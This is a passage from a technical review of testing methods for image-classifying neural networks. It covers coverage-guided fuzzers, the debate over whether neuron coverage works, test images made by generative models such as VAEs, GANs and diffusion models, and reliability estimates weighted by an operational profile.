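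This makes it unsafe to compare failure counts from different seed sets. On SVHN, DeepHunter found 4,863 failures from random seeds, while the random tester found 1,120 from the same seeds. The random tester found 8,317 when it started from low-confidence seeds, and comparing that count with DeepHunter's 4,863 would make coverage guidance look harmful.

The advantage of low-confidence seeds partly carried over to a second SVHN network with a different design. On that network, DeepHunter found 13,461 failures from low-confidence seeds, compared with 6,060 from random seeds, which fits the earlier finding that some photographs are weak seeds for several networks. However, on CIFAR-10, TensorFuzz guided by neuron coverage found more failures from high-confidence seeds (21,735) than from low-confidence ones (17,710).

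The number of seeds also matters, and adding more doesn't always help. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, TensorFuzz found fewer failures when it started with more seeds. Zhi and colleagues explain that a large starting set already covers most of the neurons, so few new images raise coverage and join the queue, and TensorFuzz has fewer new images to mutate.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a network has. Zhi and colleagues identified image files by a digital fingerprint and counted every distinct file as a separate failure. Images that differ by one irrelevant pixel have different fingerprints, so 19,590 failures could have far fewer causes. Low-confidence seeds may add to this problem because the network was already close to a mistake on each one.

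A tester who wants many failures quickly can still benefit from low-confidence seeds. Someone estimating reliability would instead choose seeds by how likely they are to occur in use. To compare tools, researchers need to give each one the same seeds, and preferably repeat the comparison with several seed sets.

### Spreading the effort over the whole test set

A tool may not use the starting seeds it is given. Vekariya and colleagues gave the fuzzer every test image that the network classified correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 images depending on the collection. They combined three rules for picking the next seed with seven coverage measures on four collections, and ran each of the 84 set-ups for 15,000 iterations. One rule came from TensorFuzz and another from DeepHunter.

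Both rules treat each image in the queue separately, so an original seed can get many turns through its altered copies if they keep raising coverage. Vekariya and colleagues therefore propose *Equalized Sampling*, which counts the turns of a seed and all its altered copies together. Once the total passes a maximum (100 by default), the tool moves on to the next image in the queue.

On average across the four collections, 77.58% of the seeds led to at least one failure under Equalized Sampling, compared with 64.61% under DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% under TensorFuzz's.

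TensorFuzz's shortlist largely explains its low figure. Only one entry on the shortlist is drawn from the whole queue, and TensorFuzz picks that entry in about a sixth of iterations, or 2,500 times in 15,000. SVHN supplied 24,166 seeds, so only about a tenth could be picked this way, and fewer than 4.1% led to a failure.

The number of iterations also limited the other two rules. On SVHN, Equalized Sampling (48.82%) and DeepHunter (48.10%) were almost level. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage. But if each iteration changes one image, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds, so a longer run might have raised both figures.

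"Seed queue utilization" is the share of seeds that led to a failure. A seed that the tool changed fifty times without fooling the network counts as unused. The measure therefore depends on the network's weakness as well as on how evenly the tool spreads its effort. On CIFAR-100, where the network classified only 74% of the original test images correctly, Equalized Sampling got failures from up to 99.4% of the seeds.

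The seven coverage measures differed enormously in running time. These are the averages for one run on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

| Coverage measure | Average time per run |
|---|---|
| LSCD (distance from the class centre) | 2 h 8 min |
| Surprise, by likelihood | 2 h 28 min |
| Surprise, by a distance that allows for the spread of the class | 2 h 32 min |
| Neuron coverage | 18 h 35 min |
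| k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections | 52 h 29 min |

The three faster measures use only the outputs of the final layer, while the other two record the activity of every neuron, so the difference in running time grows with the size of the network. For the small MNIST network, LSCD took 112 minutes and neuron coverage took 184 minutes. On CIFAR-100, LSCD took 126 minutes, neuron coverage took 40 hours, and k-multisection coverage took six and a half days.

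Vekariya and colleagues found little benefit from the extra time. On all four collections, the failures from runs guided by LSCD had higher k-multisection coverage than those from runs guided by k-multisection coverage itself (79.83% versus 75.83% on CIFAR-100).

Their results also suggest that the search doesn't always increase the measure that guides it. On three of the four collections, when likelihood-based surprise guided the search, the failures it found had lower surprise coverage than the unaltered test set. On SVHN, coverage fell from 68.6% to 52.5%. This may be because the tool keeps an altered image if it is more surprising than the image it came from, which favours high scores, whereas surprise coverage requires images at every level of surprise.

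### Retraining on the failures

Many researchers use the failures to improve the network. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures from runs guided by one coverage measure and tested it on failures from runs guided by the others. Average accuracy on those held-out failures rose from 2.82% to 80.36%, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 percentage points. The gain on the failures ranged from 61.51 points on SVHN to 86.78 on MNIST.

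As in DeepTest's retraining experiment, however, the same list of changes produced both the training and held-out images, which here also came from the same collection of seeds. Vekariya and colleagues don't report holding back any type of change, such as training without blur and testing on blur. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to handle these changes to these pictures, but not whether it copes better with unfamiliar changes or pictures.

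The starting accuracy of 2.82% also makes the gain look larger. The fuzzer selected these images because the original network misclassified them, so accuracy had to start near zero. A second network of the same quality would probably classify some of them correctly without training on any failures. Retraining a network on randomly altered images, with no coverage guidance, would give a fairer baseline.

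The small loss on the original test set should be interpreted with similar care, because the seeds came from that test set. During retraining, the network trains on altered copies of the test images with their correct labels, which may help it keep classifying the originals correctly. On CIFAR-100, though, accuracy on the original test set rose by more than 3.6 points. The fuzzer used only correctly classified images as seeds, so this rise must come from images that had not been seeds, and at least some of it can't be due to the network having seen copies of the same images.

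The same question applies to the results for TensorFuzz's seed rule. Retraining on the failures found with this rule cut accuracy on the original test images by 21.05 points on average, and by 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, in which the networks adapted too closely to variants of a few seeds. Alternatively, the other two rules may have put copies of most test images into the training data while TensorFuzz's rule did not, in which case its larger loss is closer to the true effect of retraining. Measuring accuracy on test images never used as seeds could distinguish between the two explanations.

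Zhi and colleagues had already found that retraining on fuzzed images helped much less against changes that the fuzzer hadn't made. They added failures to the original training data and tested the retrained networks on held-out failures from the same pixel changes. Average accuracy was between 47% and 53%, depending on how they had chosen the seeds. On images attacked with FGSM and PGD, it was only 15% to 16%. Low-confidence seeds had produced the most failures, but retraining on those failures gave the lowest accuracy on the held-out ones.

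### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Early evidence for neuron coverage was encouraging. DeepTest, the steering study described earlier, used neuron coverage to guide its search and reported some correlation between coverage and fault detection. DeepGauge, which introduced k-multisection coverage, found that adding adversarial images to a test set raised most of its coverage measures.

The DeepGauge result is weaker than it looks, because adding an image can never lower these measures. In the four-neuron example, the third test brought neuron coverage to 100% whether or not the network classified it correctly. A fairer experiment keeps the number of tests fixed and replaces some ordinary images with failing inputs. Guo and colleagues list five studies that did this and nine that instead added failing inputs to the set.

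Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by raising neuron coverage on purpose and recording what else changed. They added a term to two attacks, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction. The attack tries to keep this term small:

$$\omega \sum_{l} D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

Here $\text{out}_l(x+\delta)$ is the activity in layer $l$ for the altered image, $U$ is perfectly even activity, and $D$ measures the difference between the two. The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the attack promotes even activity, which makes more neurons pass the threshold.

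They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that classified digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. For each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images the network got wrong. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive, which they defined as at least 0.7.

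They also used two automatic scores to assess how natural the images looked. One is higher when another network recognizes the images easily and the images show a variety of subjects. The other measures how far the images' features are from those of the original images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, one was strong and positive, and 44 linked higher coverage with less natural images. Higher coverage could also make the predictions less evenly spread across classes, because images of some classes activate more neurons.

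These results show that higher neuron coverage does not reliably mean better tests. They give less support to the paper's stronger claim that raising coverage is likely to harm fault detection. The correlations averaged 0.09 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and −0.08 for PGD at a threshold of 0.2, so there was hardly any relationship overall. One photograph classifier had moderate positive correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 in five of its eight results.

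The design could also have produced some of the negative correlations. The attack has to both fool the network and even out its activity, and the second task can interfere with the first. Forcing coverage up in this way lowered the attack's average success from 65% without the added term to 35% at the term's highest weight. The same conflict doesn't arise in a fuzzer that changes images at random and keeps those that produce new activity.

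The naturalness results apply mainly to strong pixel attacks. The smallest PGD budget in the experiment was 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. For fog and blur, realism depends much more on how well the tool simulates them. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, since a tool may then sacrifice other things that testers want, but they don't call it useless.

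Supporters of coverage can cite the random tester in the study by Zhi and colleagues. Each tool in the study started from randomly chosen seeds and ran for 5,000 iterations.

| Data | Random tester | DeepHunter, neuron | DeepHunter, k-multisection | TensorFuzz, neuron | TensorFuzz, k-multisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 246 | 2,424 | 1,136 | 2,960 | 186 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,863 | 7,794 | 5,705 | 11,215 | 1,118 |
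| SVHN | 1,120 | 4,863 | 2,635 | 3,763 | 1,357 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,460 | 9,325 | 6,401 | 14,777 | 2,457 |

Guidance by neuron coverage found between about 3 and 12 times as many failures as random testing. This supports the guided tools but doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the random tester also picks seeds from the queue differently and keeps altered images at random, and either difference could change the count. Guidance by k-multisection coverage, a more detailed measure, found fewer failures than guidance by neuron coverage in all eight comparisons, and with TensorFuzz it did worse than random testing on three of the four collections. If the tools found failures because they explored more of the network's behaviour, one would expect the more detailed measure to do at least as well.

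Other researchers have responded to the criticism by designing new measures. Guo and colleagues report that the number of publications fell slightly in 2021, when doubts about coverage were growing, and recovered from 2022 as new methods appeared. Some of these methods follow chains of influential neurons from layer to layer. *NeuraL Coverage*, from 2023, measures how much each neuron's output varies over the tests and how the outputs in a layer vary together, so it doesn't need a threshold. However, Vekariya and colleagues cite reviews which found that the value of *NeuraL Coverage* can depend on the order of the tests and may fall when a tester adds more of them.

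*FuzzInsight* defends coverage on practical grounds, recommending the final-layer measures because they give similar results in much less time. Critics of coverage can also cite its findings, because all seven measures led to similar gains from retraining, while the rule for picking seeds made a large difference. If such different definitions of coverage work equally well, most of the gains may come from the spread of seeds and the list of changes. None of the 84 set-ups ran without coverage guidance, so the experiment can't show whether the guidance helped.

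A more modest case for coverage also applies to ordinary software. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that engineers widely use code coverage even though it may not correlate with finding faults either. They can use a low figure to find untested code, even if a high figure doesn't prove that the tests are good. This argument is harder to make for neural networks. An engineer can read an untested line of code and work out which input would reach it, but a silent neuron usually has no purpose that an engineer can read in the same way, and whether it counts as silent depends on the threshold.

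Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small, old image classifiers. Of the 89 papers in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 50 used LeNet, a family of digit classifiers from the 1990s, and comparatively few used transformers, the design behind current language models. *FuzzInsight*, published in 2026, still used a LeNet for digits and VGG-16, another old design, for photographs.

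## The learned-distribution view: new inputs from generative models

A search for new neuron activity can produce images that nobody recognizes, as can most searches that change pixels freely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey values each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ different images, nearly all of which look like static. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo argue that testers should care about the tiny fraction that a reasonable person would accept as part of the data set, because those are the images a system will receive in use. Their generator therefore searches only among images that resemble real ones.

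Nobody can define that remainder by a rule, so the generator has to learn it from examples. The *latent space* of a generative model is the set of compact numerical codes from which it makes images. A small move in this space may slant a digit or thicken its strokes. Such a move can change hundreds of pixels by far more than any usual perturbation budget allows and still leave a normal-looking digit.

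### How the models learn

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training makes this sum small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image. The left term is small when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The right term is small when the codes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the right term, the codes could form separate clusters, and a search that left a cluster would reach codes that decode to nonsense.

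Like AdvGAN, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, but its generator starts from random numbers instead of a seed. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so the user can request a picture of a castle. GANs can produce sharper pictures than simple VAEs. However, a standard GAN has no encoder, so it has no direct way to find the code of an existing photograph.

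A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program repeatedly adds a little noise to an image until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. Latent diffusion models save computing time by doing this with compact codes, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Diffusion models make the most realistic pictures of the three, but each picture takes many passes through the network.

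### SINVAD, step by step

Kang and colleagues built SINVAD around a VAE. For handwritten digits, its codes have 400 numbers. To find an image that the network misclassifies, SINVAD proceeds as follows:

1. Encode a seed from the test set.
2. Perturb its code many times with random noise, to get a population of different codes.
3. Decode every code into an image.
4. Run the network under test on each image and calculate a score.
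5. Select the ten best codes, join parts of them to form new codes, add a little noise, and return to step 3.

In step 5, SINVAD also resets randomly chosen numbers to their values in the seed's code, which keeps the search from drifting and speeds it up.

A common score for step 4 is the network's confidence in the expected class $c$ minus its highest confidence in any other class:

$$m(x') = p_c(x') - \max_{i \ne c} p_i(x')$$

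Suppose the seed is a 4, and the network gives it a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 25% chance of being a 9. Its score is the difference, 0.45. One altered image gets 55% and 40%, for a score of 0.15, and another gets 68% and 20%, for 0.48. The search keeps the image with 0.15 because the network is closer to misclassifying it. If a later image gets 44% for 4 and 51% for 9, its score is −0.07, which is negative because the network's answer has changed.

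SINVAD itself uses a different score, which it also tries to make small:

$$f(x') = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the predicted class is unchanged} \\ |E(x') - E(x)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the encoder. Every image that fails to change the prediction gets the same score, so the search can't tell a near miss from a distant one, and the random noise has to produce the first failure by luck. After that, the score favours failures whose codes are close to the seed's.

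The finished images therefore lie near the point where the network switches from one class to another. On MNIST, the gap between the two highest class probabilities averaged 0.06 for these images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, which contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the averages were 0.04 and 0.20.

People also found the digits and letters more confusing than images from pixel attacks. This makes them harder to use as tests, because if a shape is halfway between a 4 and a 9, neither answer is clearly wrong. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) considers such images less useful for this reason.

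Kang and colleagues found a use for the generated images that doesn't require a correct label for each one. They tried 1,000 times to turn each digit into each other digit and counted the successes. The search succeeded 940 times in one direction and 975 in the other between 4 and 9, but fewer than 200 times in either direction between 0 and 1. They then mixed up some training labels for pairs of classes that networks rarely confuse, retrained the networks, and repeated the test. On MNIST, with up to 10% of the labels mixed up, the share of bad labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the rise in SINVAD's success rate and 0.53 with errors on the ordinary test set. An unusually high success rate between two classes can thus reveal a training fault before test accuracy does.

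### Editing drawings and features

DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) also avoids static, but it needs no learned model of images because it edits a line drawing of the digit. Moving one control point might close the open top of a 4 and bring it closer to a 9. The result always consists of pen strokes. However, someone has to design a representation like this for each subject. That is manageable for digits, but Kang and colleagues doubt that anyone could do it for ImageNet's thousand classes.

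Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, edit the features inside a trained generator instead. They use BigGAN, a conditional GAN for ImageNet. Its early layers mostly control objects and layout, while later ones control edges and colours. If $g_i$ is layer $i$ and $o_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, their method adds an adjustment $p_i$:

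$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i$$

The adjustments start at zero, and the method follows the gradient of the tested network's output until the network gives a chosen wrong answer. A limit on the total size of the adjustments is meant to preserve the label, and human judges found that it did in about 80% of cases. Dunn and colleagues adjusted the first six of 18 layers, which can put clouds in a sky or make a dog stick out its tongue. All 1,000 of the tests they measured exceeded the usual limits on pixel changes.

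To check whether such tests reveal real faults, they planted faults in networks. For example, they retrained a classifier on a few hundred pictures in which palaces had clear skies and castles had cloudy ones, so that it learned to classify the buildings by the sky. They generated 200 tests for each faulty network, half in each direction, and counted those in which the planted feature visibly changed as expected.

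| Planted rule | First class changed to second | Second class changed to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

Dunn and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of zero for existing methods, because pixel noise can't move a handle. A stricter baseline would count the same changes for a network without the planted fault, since some skies might turn cloudy anyway when the generator makes a palace look more like a castle. The researchers also judged the images themselves, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

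They then tested whether training against pixel attacks also protects a network from feature changes. Two networks trained this way correctly classified 56% and 53% of pixel attacks made for another classifier, EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% of the feature-based tests. Tests whose correct label had changed can't explain this gap, because even if they made up a fifth of the feature-based tests, the 27% accuracy would rise to at most 34% on the rest. The evidence for two separate kinds of fault is much weaker for tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50. On those, the first network scored 36% on pixel attacks and 25% on feature changes, and the same correction would raise the 25% to as much as 31%.

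### HyNeA: steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models make better pictures than BigGAN but are harder to control. ControlNet, an established method for controlling them, attaches a second network that adds corrections to the diffusion model's internal signals and leaves the original model unchanged. Developers normally train this second network on pairs, such as outlines and matching photographs. Training it to generate failures would require a collection of failures, which the tester is still trying to find.

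Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, avoid this by training the second network afresh for every test. Their tool, HyNeA, generates a starting image $x$ and feeds the tested network's prediction into the control network. It then adjusts the control network so that the next image $x'$ has a smaller value of

$$\|x' - x\|_F + L(x', t)$$

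The first part is the pixel distance from the starting image, and $L(x', t)$ is the cross-entropy loss for a wrong answer $t$ that the tester chooses. HyNeA calculates the gradient back through the tested network and every denoising step. It stops when the prediction changes.

Weissl and colleagues tried it on three tasks: recognizing ten ImageNet classes, detecting ten attributes of faces (such as glasses or a smile) and finding five kinds of object in road scenes. They tested three ImageNet classifiers and one network for each of the other tasks, with ten tests per class or attribute. They compared it with two baselines, Mimicry and GIFTbench. Mimicry blends the codes of two images in a GAN, but it had no suitable generator for road scenes. GIFTbench repeatedly adds noise to the code of a diffusion model and keeps the most promising results.

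| Task and measure | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: predictions changed | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| ImageNet: images evaluated per test | 17–25 | 2,485–2,529 | 282–700 |
| ImageNet: seconds per test | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| Faces: predictions changed | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Faces: seconds per test | 221 | 52 | 1,217 |
| Road scenes: predictions changed | 100% | – | 72% |
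| Road scenes: seconds per test | 113 | – | 175 |

HyNeA also gave much better control over the predicted class. On ImageNet, all of its tests were classified as one of the starting image's top two classes, whereas 75% to 84% of GIFTbench's tests were classified as something else. HyNeA's images were also closer to their starting images, with a structural similarity of 0.74 to 0.78 (1 means identical), compared with about 0.2 for Mimicry.

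Counting evaluated images overstates HyNeA's efficiency advantage, because each of its evaluations includes a time-consuming gradient calculation. Running time is a fairer measure, and by that measure HyNeA is less than twice as fast as Mimicry on ImageNet. HyNeA also needs white-box access, while both baselines work without gradients.

A changed prediction isn't always a mistake. Human judges thought about 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet tests still showed the original class, but the other two tasks had no such check. On the face task, the search may remove a smile to stop the network from predicting one. The network would then be right before and after the change, but the test would still appear in the table as a success for HyNeA.

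### Codes that produce meaningless images

Searching among codes doesn't guarantee realistic images, because some codes decode to nothing recognizable. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to putting many unrelated classes in one latent space. A decoder changes its output smoothly as the code moves, so the codes between "car" and "dog" have to produce something in between. They adapt a theorem about GANs to put an upper limit on the share of valid images, $\hat\alpha$:

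$$\hat\alpha \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{D}{2L}\Big)^2 - \frac{D}{2L}\sqrt{2\log \hat K}\right)$$

$\hat K$ is the number of classes that the generator covers, $D$ is the smallest distance between images of different classes, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the image can change as the code changes. If $D/2L$ is 1, at most 7% of the images can be valid with 10 classes and 1.5% with 1,000. If $D/2L$ is 0.1, the limits rise to 80% and 69%. The distance between classes therefore matters more than their number, at least in this range. Images of different digits lie close together because they are all white strokes on black, while images of cars and dogs differ much more.

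Yuan and colleagues conclude that methods like SINVAD work only on simple data sets. This is consistent with the comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues, in which SINVAD produced invalid images on ImageNet. But Yuan and colleagues' argument depends on all classes sharing a single continuous space. BigGAN is a conditional generator, which receives the class separately, so it needs no continuous path from cars to dogs and can make recognizable images of many ImageNet classes. DeepWalk, the tool by Yuan and colleagues, also treats the classes separately.

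A search can also leave the region that the decoder learned. A code of 400 standard normal numbers nearly always has a length between 18 and 22. Adding another random code gives a length of about 28, which would almost never have occurred in training. GIFTbench takes much smaller steps, but Weissl and colleagues calculate that after the typical number of rounds in their experiments (28 on ImageNet and 9 on road scenes), a code was more likely than not to be outside the usual region. GIFTbench's score doesn't penalize this, so the search can exploit the decoder's errors much as a pixel attack exploits a classifier's.

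*Truncation* is one way to keep codes in familiar territory. It moves each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 0.6$, a number that was 2 above its average ends up 1.2 above it. Lower values of $\psi$ usually give more realistic but less varied images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* measured the effect of $\psi$ on tests from StyleGAN2, a GAN that applies its code layer by layer. Most experiments used *style mixing*, which blends a code with that of a rival class, to find the smallest blend that changes the prediction. In each setting, the search produced 25 images with changed predictions, and two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its class.

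| Setting | MNIST: valid images / codes tried | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 / 504 | 23 / 431 | 13 / 275 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 / 455 | 24 / 392 | 17 / 158 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 / 448 | 25 / 526 | 16 / 118 |
| Adaptive | 15 / 161 | 22 / 169 | 13 / 255 |
| First flip | 19 / 499 | 25 / 93 | 16 / 266 |

When a starting image is unsuitable, the adaptive setting reduces $\psi$ until the image passes an automatic check, rather than discarding it. "First flip" reduces $\psi$ until the prediction changes, without blending.

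On MNIST, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid images, and the adaptive setting needed about 11 codes per valid image, compared with 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting was hardly better than no truncation, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 needed 7 codes per valid image. According to the paper's abstract, mixing finds more faults than truncation alone, but first flip was by far the most efficient method on Fashion-MNIST. A tester would have to tune the setting for each data set because the best one varies, and differences of two or three images out of 25 could be chance.

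Truncation also makes the valid images less varied, which counting them doesn't reveal. On MNIST, the average perceptual difference between valid images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$. This matters because a tester may need a strangely written but legible 7, and truncation makes such a digit more ordinary.

### Generated images as seeds

SINVAD's search for misclassified images starts from an existing test image. Feature perturbation, HyNeA and the truncation experiments instead start from a picture generated from a random code. Dunn and colleagues call this picture a "test seed". Testers can generate an unlimited number of seeds, and they can adjust the generator's internal layers because the generator made the picture.

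The label of a generated seed is just the class that the tester requested, and nobody has checked that the image matches it. If the generator draws a tiger shark when asked for a hammerhead, every later comparison uses the wrong label. For ImageNet and road scenes, Weissl and colleagues kept a seed only if the network under test detected the requested class. This check can discard real failures, such as a good picture of a hen that the network doesn't recognize. For faces, they requested no attributes, so the only reference was the network's own prediction on the seed.

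When seeds are generated, the share with a failing variant also describes only one generator at one setting, and changing $\psi$ may change it. If 30% of test photographs have a failing variant, by contrast, that figure describes a known collection, and a developer can look up which photographs are fragile.

SINVAD's new images stay linked to the seed image only as well as its VAE can reconstruct that seed. Kang and colleagues passed ImageNet-32 test images through a simple VAE and an advanced one without perturbing the latent codes. A ten-class classifier scored 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on the advanced VAE's reconstructions and 32.6% on the simple VAE's. A tester should therefore first run the network on the decoded, unperturbed seed, so that errors caused by the VAE aren't mistaken for failures of the network.

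### Realistic attacks

An attacker can run these searches too. Dunn and colleagues look for an image to which the network gives a chosen wrong label $t$ by a clear margin $c$:

$$f_t(x') - \max_{y \ne t} f_y(x') > c$$

where $f_y(x')$ is the network's confidence in class $y$. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter would want exactly this, with "harmless" as the chosen label. Kang and colleagues cite work from 2018 by Song and colleagues, who used a class-conditional GAN to construct *unrestricted adversarial examples*. These are images that people recognize but the network misclassifies, with no requirement to stay close to an existing image.

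High robust accuracy within a small pixel budget doesn't guarantee robustness to generated images, because the attacker doesn't have to start from a photograph in the test set. SINVAD's search doesn't need gradients, so an attacker who can only query the system could use it if the system allows enough queries.

As with tilted photographs, readers can't tell from a realistic image how the generator chose it. Mimicry evaluated roughly 2,500 images for each finished ImageNet test, whereas ordinary users don't search thousands of pictures for one that fools the network.

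### What the generator never learned

A generator trained on incomplete data may be unable to produce the missing cases. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if a collection of faces includes few people from some ethnic group, SINVAD's VAE will rarely generate such faces, and the tests may miss the network's errors on them. Dunn and colleagues found that their method easily removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added leaves to lemons. They suspect a similar gap is the cause, as BigGAN probably rarely generates lemons with leaves.

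The problem is worst when the generator and the network under test were trained on the same collection. The network is likely to fail on scenes missing from that collection, and the generator is unlikely to produce them. Generators can also lose unusual examples that the collection does contain. When Kang and colleagues encoded an oddly written 7 with very short codes, different VAEs turned it into a 3, a 4 and a 9.

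Yuan and colleagues reply that a learned space contains more than its training images. Suppose every Border Collie in a collection is either lying down and facing right or standing and facing left. A model that learns posture and direction as separate traits can also draw a collie lying down and facing left. Similarly, a generator that has learned vehicle type and colour separately could supply new combinations, such as a familiar vehicle in an unfamiliar colour, but it has no comparable way to draw a kind of vehicle absent from its data.

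Dunn and colleagues defend the approach more modestly, arguing that a generator only has to cover enough of the data to find some faults. That is sufficient for a tester looking for faults to fix, but a tester who finds none can't conclude that the network is safe, because the generator may be unable to make the dangerous inputs.

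## The expected-use view: weighting failures by how often they would occur

A generated image can look natural and still show something the system will almost never encounter. Testers interested in reliability therefore weight each failure by how likely it is to occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a 1984 finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional programs would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Fixing those bugs would hardly change anything for users.

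They use the term *operational adversarial example* for a failure with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is a stricter requirement than looking natural. A realistic picture of a reindeer on the road looks natural, but it isn't operational for a delivery van that drives only in Cairo.

### Where the profile comes from

To apply these weights, the tester needs the operational profile, which a balanced test set often can't supply. Zhao and colleagues suggest using data from earlier applications, data from simulations, or existing data that experts have rescaled. None of this data needs labels, so the developer of a digit classifier for price tags could photograph a few thousand tags without recording the digits on them.

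A collection of photographs doesn't directly give the probability of a new one. *Kernel density estimation* fills the gaps by placing a smooth bump on every recorded input and adding up the bumps. For inputs described by a single number, the estimate is

$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\Big(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\Big)$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the recorded inputs, $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ is its width. If the bumps are too narrow, only near-copies of recorded inputs count as likely. If they are too wide, the estimate blurs common and rare inputs together.

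### Adding up the cells

The reliability model of Zhao and colleagues divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. If $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell's inputs that the network gets wrong, the probability of a misclassification is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

Here is an invented example with only three cells.

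| Cell | Probability in use | Share that fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0077 |

The network will fail on 0.77% of inputs in use. A tester who ignored the profile and ran 1,000 tests in each of the three cells would find about 521 failures, a rate of 17.4%. Those failures are useful for finding faults, but the rate is more than 20 times the failure rate in use.

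Rare conditions can still matter when failures are weighted by use. Cell C receives only one input in a hundred but accounts for 65% of the expected failures. Halving the share of its inputs that fail would help almost as much as removing every failure from A and B.

For a real classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make the cells so small that, as far as the data show, no cell contains two classes.
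2. Estimate each cell's probability from the density at its centre.
3. Give the cell the label of the data points inside it. If it has none, run the network on random inputs from the cell and use the most common prediction as the label.
4. Draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
5. Multiply each cell's failing share by its probability and add up the results.

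If a cell turns out to contain data from two classes after all, the model assumes that every input in it fails.

In its basic version, this procedure assumes that the existing data represent future use. It also assumes that each cell has one true label and that inputs within a cell are equally likely. The confidence limits further assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

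Labelling empty cells is the weakest step, because it assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If the network gets a whole cell wrong, the vote will produce the wrong label, and the model will record no failures there.

### What the model estimated

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on two image collections and three sets of points in a square, one of which came from a Siemens Mobility challenge.

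| Data | Error on the test set | Plain average over cells | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the Siemens data because many points lie near the boundary between classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST, weighting cut the estimate by about two thirds.

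If the test set is a fair sample of future use, as the basic model assumes, its error rate is already an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, so the gaps between the first and last columns need an explanation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower estimates for the point data to the robustness of those networks. But the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data, so another possible cause is that sparse data leave more empty cells, where the network's own votes can hide its errors.

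The upper confidence limits also look too close to the estimates. For the Siemens data, the published 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The model's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and the published limits match it only if the column labeled variance contains standard deviations. If that column does contain variances, the limit should be about 0.9%.

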